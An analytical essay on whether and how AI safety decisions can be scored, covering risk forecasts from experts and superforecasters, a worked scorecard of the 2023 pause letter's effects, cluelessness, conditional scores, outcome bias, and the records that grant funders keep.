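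Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate document and asks readers to follow its policy on sharing them, which limits their use in a public argument about a particular grant. More than half of the people it approached didn't answer. Those who did were chosen from one field, so even if they agreed, critics like Landau-Taylor, who thinks the field's whole approach to governments is mistaken, might not share their view. They answered around the time ChatGPT came out, before the Bletchley summit and before any company had published a safety framework. Someone who favoured alerting governments in 2022 might have changed their mind after seeing what governments did.

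Repeating the survey with the four early measures as the goals would be useful. Respondents could say whether an increase in each would be good and what would change their answer. Publishing the spread of answers would show for which measures most informed people agree on whether an increase is good or bad. The answers would still be opinions, and they could be wrong about all four measures.

### Whose estimates should count?

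The value of an event depends on whose risk estimate it changes, and the experts' estimate is about 67 times as high as the superforecasters'. One way to choose between the two estimates is to check which group's forecasts have been more accurate so far.

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, including superforecasters and experts in various fields, predicted short- and long-run risks to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. These cover AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well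 overall.

The accuracy check weakens one commenter's argument about the adversarial collaboration. He thought that if a long and complicated argument fails to persuade smart people with good track records, it's probably not good enough. He also pointed out that people who worry about AI would be among the most important in history if they were right, which gives them a reason to believe it. Another commenter had answered that predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than predicting that things will go on as before. The accuracy check doesn't affect the point about motives, but it makes the superforecasters' records look like a weaker reason to prefer their estimates.

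The check doesn't support the worried group much either. The median expert in the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 3 percent, compared with the worried group's 20 percent in the collaboration, so these weren't the same sort of experts. Being right about renewable energy in 2025 is also weak evidence about human extinction in 2100. The institute says most of the collaboration's questions will be settled in 2030, and it leaves open how much the results should affect trust in estimates for 2100.

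Even if we trust both estimates equally, the combined risk depends on how we average them. The ordinary average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent. Many forecasters prefer the geometric average of the odds, which stops one large estimate from dominating. The odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, and the square root of their product is 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7 percent. The choice of average changes the combined risk by a factor of six, which is more than the expected change from any single question in the table.

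### A change of one in a million

Most decisions that funders want to score would change the risk much less than the events in these studies. Suppose a grant lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, from 17 percent to 16.9999 percent. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average. The grant could easily be excellent, but no forecast will show a change that small.

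As with forecasts of when AGI will arrive, ordinary revisions are far larger than the effect of the grant. Seven of the superforecasters in the conditional trees study answered another survey some months after the main one. Two had raised their estimates, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent, while five hadn't changed theirs. The group's average rose from 0.25 to 0.94 percent, an increase about 6,900 times the effect of the grant. The researchers couldn't say whether the increase came from the news or from thinking harder about the question.

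Asking more people doesn't solve this. Suppose one group of forecasters estimates the risk with the grant, another estimates it without, and estimates within each group typically vary by 10 percentage points. Each group would need about 80 billion people for a difference of one in a million to stand out clearly from chance. Asking the same people both questions would remove most of the random variation, but they would only be reporting what they already think about the grant.

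The value of information is even smaller at this scale, because it shrinks with the square of the effect. If the grant has a 50 percent chance of going ahead, learning whether it does scores about two trillionths of the maximum. The lowest nonzero score for any question in the conditional trees study, 0.02 percent, is about 100 million times larger. A low score doesn't make the grant worthless, because the score measures how much an event would teach a forecaster about the risk, while a funder wants to know how much a decision changes it.

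The practical way around this is to ask about something large and then divide. Forecasters might judge that doubling the amount of alignment research would lower the risk by one percentage point. A grant that pays for one ten-thousandth of the increase would get credit for lowering the risk by one in a million. This calculation assumes that the grant is like the average of the others, which a funder could partly check by looking at the work. It also assumes that the doubling would help. If the extra research sped up AI enough to outweigh its benefits, the forecasters' estimate would have the wrong sign, and so would the precise score that each grant got from it.

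## How does one decision fare on all four measures?

Forecasts of the final risk are too imprecise to show the effect of a single grant or campaign, but anyone can score one decision by hand on the four early measures. The open letter of March 2023 is a good example because it is public and dated, its organisers stated their aims, and its admirers and critics mostly agree about what happened next.

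### What the institute asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. About a week later, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research.

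The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else who signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, first saw the text when the institute asked for a signature. The letter's page shows 31,810 signatures. That number is somewhat uncertain, because somebody added false names after the letter leaked early, and a paper that two MIT students wrote in spring 2023 gives a total of more than 50,000.

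The "central hope" in the FAQs was that the racing companies would pause and work out together how to proceed more safely. The letter failed by that standard. But in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. China Daily (2023) quoted him giving a similar aim in April, so he didn't invent it after the six months ran out.

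Most of the early signatories seem to have thought the same. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of them, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with "almost every line" but wanted a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the market. The sample is small and the paper was not peer-reviewed, but the interviews took place within weeks of the letter, before anyone knew its outcome.

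An event belongs on the letter's scorecard only if the letter contributed to it. Below, the letter's link to an event is strong if the people who acted cited the letter, moderate if signatories took part in the event, and weak if only the timing fits.

### Did anyone pause?

No frontier developer agreed to pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wouldn't commit to it (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). Six months after the letter, The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* (2023) reported no serious plans for a pause and said Google was preparing to release its Gemini model. On the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, conceded that the companies had if anything sped up (*The Pause Letter*, 2024).

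OpenAI may have done much of what the institute asked without agreeing to it. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. In May he told the Senate under oath that it had no plans to do so in the next six months. Someone who checked only whether OpenAI had started on GPT-5 would have recorded a success. But Altman's April remark corrected an early version of the letter, which had said that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, so the letter probably didn't influence his plans.

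Peter Reiner, a professor who signed, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. He thought they had slowed down but said nobody could know. If he was right, and the leading companies slowed by 5 percent (an invented figure) for six months, every later milestone would arrive about nine days later. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT moved things one to four weeks earlier.

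The letter could also have sped up AI development by advertising AI. In its FAQs, the institute responds to the complaint that the letter fuels hype by saying that the progress is real. That doesn't settle whether a warning from famous technologists attracts investors. If it does, the added investment could easily cancel out a slowdown of nine days.

The pauses of 2026 came more than three years later, after the companies' own security failures.

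### Musk's company

Musk signed the letter and launched his AI company, xAI, in the same year, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter led to xAI. If it did, the letter did harm by adding a frontier developer that has a lot of computing power and seems careless, given its F in the institute's safety index.

The episode shows that a signature is poor evidence of what a signatory will do. In June 2023 Musk said that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to the pause and had wanted to put his view on record (Fortune 2023). Someone who expects no pause can sign without giving up his own plans. Musk seems to have had such plans early. A news story about the European response to the letter, reposted by DP Tribune, has a headline about his intention to build an AI called TruthGPT.

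The letter didn't necessarily lead Musk to create xAI. He had already helped found OpenAI and could well have started a competitor without the letter. Anything he set in motion before 22 March can't be an effect of it. The letter would deserve some of the blame if the other companies' refusal to pause persuaded him to start xAI, but establishing that would take evidence of his reasons, such as his messages from that spring.

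A pause that worked might have helped him more than one that failed. It would have applied only to training above GPT-4's level, which only OpenAI had reached, so every other company could have kept training until it caught up. In its FAQs, the institute answers a similar worry about other countries by saying that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. GPT-4 did lead Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, which supports this answer. But a six-month pause could have used up about half of that lead, and in the race model a shorter lead makes the leader less careful.

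The signatories also had less to give up than the people who didn't sign. Two of them, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, ran AI companies, but neither company had a language model close to GPT-4. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) first covered the letter.

One measure is how seriously developers take safety. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, as the six months ended, but only the timing connects it to the letter. That same month Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that no major company had committed to openness about its training data. He summed up the half-year as talk and "photo opportunities, but not enough action".

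### Governments

The letter's best-documented effect is in Brussels. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act said in a call to action (European Parliament, 2023) that they agreed with the letter's core message, though not with its more alarmist statements. They promised rules in the Act for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4) and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a global summit. The Act now imposes duties on the developers of such models.

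The letter's link to the lawmakers' statement is strong, but its link to the law is only moderate. The twelve members wrote that public access to powerful AI, and its rapid improvement over the previous year, had prompted them to reconsider their work. One of the Act's two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache, called the letter unnecessarily alarmist and described it as "another signal" that the subject needed political attention, according to Fox News. Lawmakers who already had several signals might well have acted without the letter. The institute had also supported the Act before publishing the letter, so even a provision that clearly came from the institute could be the result of its ordinary lobbying.

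UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, reacted faster. On 30 March it urged governments to implement its ethical framework for AI, and Fox News linked this call to the letter. The institute says that UNESCO used the letter to press its members, but all of them had already endorsed the framework in November 2021, so the letter gave UNESCO an occasion to repeat an existing request.

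Tegmark counts the US Senate's hearings among the letter's results. A Senate subcommittee questioned Altman on 16 May 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). Marcus testified alongside him, as Fortune (2023) reported, and Stability AI sent the senators a written submission, so signatories did take part. But the hearing came less than six months after ChatGPT and two months after GPT-4, which would have been reason enough to call OpenAI's chief executive even without the letter. The senators also did not take up the pause. According to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*, the consensus in the room was that AI would keep growing at the same pace.

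The letter's link to the British summit of November 2023 is weaker. The European lawmakers had asked Brussels and Washington, not London, to hold a summit. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's taskforce on foundation models, had signed the letter, although that doesn't mean the letter got him the job. A more plausible influence is a one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Tegmark would presumably answer that the letter had made it safe for them to sign, and he may be right, but nobody has shown it.

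The result also depends on when the measurement is taken. On the first anniversary, Aguirre could list President Biden's executive order on AI, the summit declaration that 28 countries had signed, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. Trump revoked the order ten months later. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, the hearing was about beating China, and he argued against regulation that would slow American companies down.

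### Research

The letter included a request for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". A year later Aguirre was still making the same request. The government testing institutes that came out of the British summit employ technical staff, but the case for crediting the letter with the institutes is as weak as the case for crediting it with the summit.

The numbers of alignment papers at the main conferences and of people in the field have risen steeply since 2023, but ChatGPT, new training programmes and larger grants could each explain much of that growth. The Decoder mentions one piece of technical work by signatories from those six months, a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to make AI systems safe through mathematical proof. Both men had worried about AI for years, so the letter didn't bring them into the field. An easy way to look for people it did bring in would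 be to ask about the letter in the next career survey that a funder runs, although respondents who were already drifting towards the field might overrate its influence.

### The same scorecard, read twice

Here are the entries, with the sign two people would give each one. One thinks delay and state involvement reduce the risk of catastrophe. The other thinks they intensify a race between nations or lead to a larger jump in capabilities later.

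| Entry | Link to the letter | Delay and state involvement help | They feed a race or a later jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies may have slowed by a few days | Weak | + | − |
| xAI becomes a frontier developer | None shown | − | − |
| UNESCO repeats its call | Fairly strong | Slightly + | 0 |
| European lawmakers promise rules for foundation models | Strong for the promise, moderate for the law | + | − |
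| Senate hearing of May 2023 | Moderate | + | − |
| British summit and testing institutes | Weak | + | + or − |
| More alignment research | None found | + | + |

They can agree on every date and link and still reach opposite totals. The slowdown, the European rules and the Senate hearing all change sign, and the letter plausibly made a noticeable difference only to the rules and the hearing. xAI and research keep their sign, but neither has an established link to the letter.

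The summit doesn't clearly belong in either column. Someone who fears a race between nations ought to welcome 28 governments promising to cooperate, but might dislike the testing institutes because their findings could also help an army.

Even for someone who favours delay, the total can depend on how much credit and blame the letter gets. Suppose the three government entries together lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points and xAI raised it by 0.4. If the letter gets 10 percent of the credit for the government entries, it lowered the risk by 0.06 points through them. If it also bears more than 15 percent of the blame for xAI, it raised the risk overall. These numbers are invented, and a scorer would have trouble defending 10 percent over 2 or 30.

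The critic's worry about a later jump matters little here. Companies didn't pause, so no unused computing power built up. Even if every developer had paused for six months and then returned to the trend in a single step, the jump would have been only about 1.8-fold, because the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The case against the letter therefore depends on the critic's other worry, the race.

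Tegmark told Albergotti that the rivalry with China was "overhyped" and that lobbyists used it to defeat regulation. The 2025 hearing fits his account fairly well, because the witness who warned senators against slowing down was the head of an AI company. It also fits the critic's account if senators first learned from the 2023 warnings that AI was worth racing for. Reading what the senators who spoke of China in 2025 had said about AI before March 2023 would help show which account is more accurate.

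### What people say about it now

The institute's leaders think the letter was right and the companies' response was damning. Aguirre wrote that developers had shown beyond all doubt that they were committed mainly to speed, and that safety would have to come from outside. Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, also concluded that companies won't pause voluntarily. His main example was Anthropic, which he said was doing the same thing as OpenAI within two years. Analytics India Magazine quotes him suggesting that society build a "pause button" to use if AI starts to look much more dangerous.

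The institute has since changed what it asks for. Its later statement on superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition with no set number of months. The prohibition would end once development has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Russell, who signed both, describes the newer one as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a moratorium in the usual sense.

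Some critics think the letter did nothing. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, dismissed it as virtue signalling. Others think such warnings do harm. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) treated the call as a revival of the 2023 letter. It argued that governments couldn't enforce a pause on a large country that refused, and that trying to would require surveillance of computing worldwide. It also argued that talk of catastrophic risk encourages Washington to treat AI as a weapon in its competition with China, as it once treated encryption.

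The dates in that article complicate the charge of militarisation. President Trump ordered classified testing of frontier models two days before Anthropic published its post, so the post can't have caused the order, though years of earlier warnings might have contributed. The article also points out that humanity has survived the three years since the letter. This is weak evidence against the letter, because the institute warned of a growing risk without giving a date for a catastrophe.

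The objection about enforcement is stronger, and it applies as much to Hendrycks's pause button as to the letter. Anthropic promised research on how countries could verify a slowdown. But when the Internet Governance Project earlier tried to set up a neutral international body for tracing cyberattacks, it found that the obstacle was getting rival governments to commit, rather than working out what to build.

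## Can these decisions be scored at all yet?

Two people can agree about everything the 2023 open letter caused and still disagree about whether it did good, and the same is true of AI safety's record as a whole. Some people think the overall verdict is clear, some think nobody can reach one, and others think a verdict is possible as long as the scorer states the beliefs it depends on.

### The claim that the verdict is clear

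Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing helped to start the field, has said that the net impact of everyone involved in launching OpenAI is their part in its "huge negative impact", and that anything else they did is a rounding error. A forum commenter thought that recruiting people into the field has probably done far more harm than good if it led to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though it isn't clear that those companies should count.

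A defender replied that the speed-up had not taken away much useful preparation time, and that a world without the field would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal, who also holds the positive view, invites doubters to discuss it with her in person.

Each side weights the early measures without stating the weights. Yudkowsky gives so much weight to the earlier arrival of transformative AI and an extra competitor that research, public concern and government attention can't make up for them. The defender gives speed very little weight and gives a lot to the number of people who understand the danger. Suppose both accept that the field brought transformative AI forward by a year and that its other effects lowered the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. If each lost month adds 0.2 points of risk, the field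 lowered the risk by 0.6 points overall. If each month adds 0.3 points, it raised the risk by 0.6. Nobody has measured any of these figures, so neither side can base its confidence on them.

*What just happened?*, by Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, strengthens the negative case in one respect by tracing how safety researchers at three companies helped to build the first chatbots. Dario Amodei led the scaling of GPT-3 at OpenAI, partly on the grounds that better safety research needed more capable models. DeepMind paid fairly little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and started work on its first large language model in 2020. Anthropic's first paper described building a chatbot as alignment research.

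People at these companies often defended such work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. But Ngo points out that the most likely replacement was another safety researcher with the same excuse. If any of ten people would have done the work in another's place, each one's counterfactual effect is close to zero, while the effect of all ten together may be large. Adding up scores for individual researchers' decisions can therefore give a very different result from scoring the whole field, and would miss most of the harm.

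Even so, Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He says knowing that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he can't do reliably. He is confident only that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they say they want shouldn't be trusted with great power. That is a judgment about conduct, and it would stand even if the speed-up turned out to be harmless.

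Judgments that looked clear have also gone out of date quickly. According to *Have we already lost?*, people used to be suspicious of any plan that relied on Anthropic having some of the best models. By 2026 Anthropic was level with OpenAI despite having less computing power, and the same plans looked much more plausible. Someone who had given a decision to join or fund Anthropic a low score because they expected the company to fall behind would have to raise it. Someone who fears an AI race might instead lower the score further because Anthropic succeeded.

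### The claim that nobody can know

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and almost anything a person does may have huge effects that nobody can foresee. Lenman uses the example to argue against the view that consequences alone decide whether an act is right.

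In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. In simple cluelessness, there is no reason to expect an act's unknown effects to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out in expectation. For example, helping someone across a road may change who meets whom and which children are later born. Greaves doesn't find this kind very troubling. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, and no agreed way to weigh those reasons. Decisions about AI safety involve complex cluelessness. People have argued in detail both that the 2017 grant to OpenAI helped and that it did harm.

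A single probability seems too precise in such a case. Some philosophers therefore represent a person's beliefs with the set of all probabilities that the evidence allows. One option is then better than another only if it does better under every probability in the set.

In an invented example, a grant brings transformative AI forward by 5 to 10 months, and each month adds 0.2 to 0.4 points of risk. The grant also pays for 100 to 150 researchers, each of whom removes 0.01 to 0.02 points. The speed-up adds 1 to 4 points and the research removes 1 to 3, so the grant's net effect ranges from a 2-point reduction in risk to a 3-point increase. On these estimates, funding the grant is neither better nor worse than not funding it.

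This doesn't mean the two options are equally good. If they were, any small improvement to the grant would make it the better option. But if the grantee also did something certain to lower the risk by half a point, the range would become −2.5 to +2.5, and it would still be unclear which option is better.

Using the midpoint of the original range, +0.5, would give a definite answer, but it assumes that errors in each direction are equally likely, an assumption with no more support than the weights had.

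Better data on the early measures would narrow the range without necessarily settling the sign. Suppose researchers somehow learned exactly how many months and how many researchers the grant had added:

| What is known | Speed-up adds | Research removes | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 months, 100–150 researchers | 1 to 4 points | 1 to 3 points | −2 to +3 |
| Exactly 7 months, 120 researchers | 1.4 to 2.8 points | 1.2 to 2.4 points | −1 to +1.6 |
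| Exactly 10 months, 100 researchers | 2 to 4 points | 1 to 2 points | 0 to +3 |

In the second row, perfect measurement narrows the range from 5 points wide to 2.6, but the sign is still unknown. In the last row, the data rule out a benefit, because the speed-up is the largest, and the number of researchers the smallest, that anyone had thought possible. The value of a month and of a researcher is still uncertain, and counting months and researchers more carefully won't reduce that uncertainty.

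New information can also widen the range. In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni stresses that people haven't thought of many of the ways their actions could turn out, and have only a vague idea of many others. He argues that the estimates a person could reasonably hold therefore vary so widely that concern for everyone's welfare alone doesn't favour one large-scale strategy over another. The 2026 break-ins are an example. Someone who estimated in 2022 how much good it would do to test models for hacking skills probably didn't list an attack on an outside company among the possible harms.

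Greaves's own examples of complex cluelessness include giving to a malaria charity, which also changes the size of future populations in ways that are hard to evaluate. If complex cluelessness rules out a verdict on AI safety, it may rule out one on most charity. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, and others take it as a sign that the standard is too strict. The limits of the range are also a matter of judgment. Someone who thinks an effect of +3 is absurd, and caps the range at −0.1, has a clear verdict again.

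A funder still has to decide what to do with the money, and declining to fund a grant also has an effect that nobody can estimate well. Karnofsky instead works with odds of slightly better than even. A person who really has 51 percent confidence can act on it, and the extra 1 percent is worth a lot when the stakes are large, but an honest range of 40 to 60 percent gives no such advantage. Reasons that don't depend on the final outcome, such as a duty not to mislead the public, apply in either case.

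### Scores with the beliefs attached

Someone who works on MATS, a training programme, wrote on a forum that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every job making AI more capable. At that ratio, the programme does more good than harm if eight safety researchers do more good than one capabilities researcher does harm. The same person guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers, but said 10 would not be unreasonable. On either guess, the programme does far more good than harm.

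Other people would give a very different ratio, and much of the difference depends on how hard alignment is. The units below are invented.

| Belief about alignment | Good done by one safety researcher | Harm done by one capabilities researcher | Score for nine alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy, so companies would mostly solve it anyway | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Hard, but current research helps | 1 | 1 | +7 |
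| So hard that current research barely helps and lost time is costly | 0.1 | 2 | −1.2 |

The score could be written like this:

> Compared with not running the programme, training these nine people lowered the risk of catastrophe if current alignment research is useful, and raised it if that research is nearly useless. We will withdraw this claim if fewer than half of the graduates take safety jobs.

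The first sentence gives the alternative and the belief. The second gives the condition that reverses the sign, so a critic who thinks current research is useless can see that the disagreement is about the research, not the programme. The third gives something anyone can check within a few years. The count of safety jobs has a weakness, since a safety job at a company that is racing may help the company race, and a careful scorer would explain how they counted those jobs.

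A reader who is unsure which row applies can weight each row's score by how likely that row seems. Chances of 30, 50 and 20 percent for the three rows give an average score of about +3.5. A 90 percent chance of the last row and 5 percent for each of the others gives about −0.7.

People do state beliefs of this kind. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares problems by the person-years they took, and judges alignment harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. It guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done. The total effort needed would then be five to ten times what people have put in so far. If the effort to date is growing by 40 percent a year, as the field's head count did between 2022 and 2025, reaching that total takes roughly five to seven years. A decision that delayed transformative AI from year four to year five would score well on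 those beliefs. Someone who expects it in fifteen years would see little gain from the same delay. (AI systems may soon do much of the research, which would break the link between head count and effort.)

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) presents the view that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. That view also fits the middle row best. The two essays reach similar conclusions from different evidence, which is mildly reassuring, but each is one person's impression.

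Conditional scores can mislead because anyone can pick a condition that makes their own decision look good. Ngo describes this with the overhang argument for speeding up AI. People defended speeding up algorithms, investment or public understanding by assuming that some other input would hold AI back later. Whenever somebody started speeding up that input too, the assumed limit shifted to another one.

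Ngo's clearest example is Sam Altman's argument, around 2022, that faster progress in algorithms would help prevent a computing overhang. The argument makes sense only if the supply of computing power stays limited. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind, but outsiders can't tell because he hadn't said beforehand what would change it. Ngo therefore asks people who make complicated decisions to state the beliefs behind them, and then to admit when events disprove those beliefs or say publicly that they have changed them. He thinks individuals should do this in their own names, because nobody has to answer for a group statement.

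### Judging a decision by its reasoning

A conditional score still depends on guesses about the final outcome. Judging the reasoning behind a decision doesn't require those guesses, but people do it badly once they know what happened next.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed in five experiments that people judge decisions partly by their outcomes. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His doctor goes ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated that decision higher when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the man had died.

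Nothing about the decision differs between the two versions. If the man dies at 55 in the bad case, the operation gives an average age at death of

0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8 years,

which is 3.8 years more than without it, before counting the relief from pain. Of 100 doctors who made this choice, about eight would lose the patient and get a worse rating for the same reasoning. Participants who were asked whether the outcome should count said that it shouldn't, but it affected their ratings all the same.

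Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything relevant that the doctor knew, so they could learn nothing more about his judgment from the outcome. Outsiders who judge a funder usually know only some of its reasons, so for them a bad result is weak evidence that the reasoning was bad, and a long run of bad results is better evidence. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was relying on results when he told Bergal that any rule of thumb against working on MATS early seems to have been "wrecked by posterity". This is a fair comment on a rule that people might apply to many programmes, but it is weaker evidence about whether starting MATS was a sensible bet.

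The 2017 grant is hard to score without knowing what the funder was thinking. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, so $30 million looked like about 3 percent of the total. TechCrunch later reported that only $133 million of the pledges had arrived, which would make the grant more than a fifth of OpenAI's donations. Critics say the foundation therefore did much more to establish OpenAI than it realised. Whether the foundation reasoned badly depends on how likely it thought the other donors were to pay. It did disclose a possible source of bias on its grant page, which states that Amodei and Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were advising the foundation and living with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister.

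DeepMind is harder to judge because its founders' reasons are partly guesswork. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* speculates that they hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could then check their work without anyone racing them. A race did follow, but that alone doesn't make the plan foolish. It depends more on whether the founders should have expected a lead to provoke rivals. Google already owned DeepMind in 2015, when Altman wrote to Musk that, if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Notes from DeepMind's early years on how likely a rival was would be better evidence than the fact that one appeared.

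### What a funder would have to write down

Judging the reasoning behind a grant requires a record from before anyone knew the results. It should contain:

- probabilities for events that will be settled within a few years, each with a date;
- the reasons for the grant, and the best alternative use of the money;
- the beliefs that would reverse the decision if they were false;
- the events that would make the funder stop or change course.

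For the OpenAI grant, the forecasts could have covered whether the other donors would pay, whether OpenAI would remain purely a non-profit (it set up a for-profit company in 2019), and whether the board seat would change any major decision. The foundation spread its payments over three years, which gave it two natural dates to check its conditions.

AI safety funders keep some of these records. Open Philanthropy's staff have assigned probabilities to the results of many of their grants, and in 2022 the foundation reported that the several hundred forecasts it had scored were reasonably well calibrated. These forecasts mostly concern outcomes such as hiring and publishing, so they test whether staff understand their grantees, not whether the grantees make catastrophe less likely. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, says it includes numerical predictions when it recommends a grant.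 The Long-Term Future Fund has reviewers score each application from −5 to +5, and has approved those averaging above a threshold, which it once gave as 2.9.

The sharpest criticism comes from the head of an advocacy group in Washington that closed in 2025 after all of these funders turned it down. He published their rejection letters, which contain no scores or benchmarks. Open Philanthropy wrote that his group's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar", without explaining what that bar was or how it had measured the impact. He wants funders to publish scoring sheets like the ones he used for homelessness services, where a project could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised.

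He has an obvious interest in the matter, and a letter to an applicant doesn't show what a funder keeps in its files. But his complaint applies whether or not his group deserved the money, because outsiders can't tell whether a funder applied its criteria consistently if they never see them.

Grantmakers gave the critic several replies. One feared that applicants would try to maximize their scores, for instance by holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. The critic answered that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and can overrule the total score if it explains why. Another grantmaker said his fund deliberately uses reviewers with different principles, so it has no common criteria. The critic suggested that each reviewer could publish their own criteria.

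The most serious reply is that nobody can make the estimates. One grantmaker proposed comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that correct estimates were so difficult that funders mostly have to rely on qualitative best guesses. The critic answered that funders who can't estimate even the order of magnitude don't know enough to choose between individual grants.

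That retort goes too far, because a reviewer can tell a competent team from an incompetent one without knowing how much either will lower the risk. Homelessness services do have an advantage that AI safety lacks, since everyone agrees that more apartments are better. Giving points for congressional meetings would mean assuming that government attention is good. But the assumption would at least be public, and someone who fears a national race could object to it. The critic estimates that designing and explaining such criteria would cost about half a percent of the money given away.

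Written records help even people who are trying to be honest about their own past. When Ngo reread an old post criticising the field's silence about AI companies, he found he had strongly downvoted it, and he thinks he did so for fear of alienating OpenAI. Christiano's defence of RLHF is one of the few retrospectives by an influential researcher. Ngo gives him some credit for it but finds it defensive. In a retrospective written six years after the work, the author's beliefs at the time are hard to separate from later ones.

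Records should also cover what people chose not to do. A researcher who replied to *What just happened?* says that in early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts, and decided not to publish them. He says groups get almost no credit for holding back such ideas. A group could claim that credit later if it gave a dated note of its decision to someone outside the group.

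Funders have good reasons to keep some records, such as frank opinions about named applicants, private at first. They could remove those opinions and publish their forecasts and stopping conditions after five years. Any forecasts or stopping conditions that Open Philanthropy wrote for the 2017 grant are already old enough to publish.
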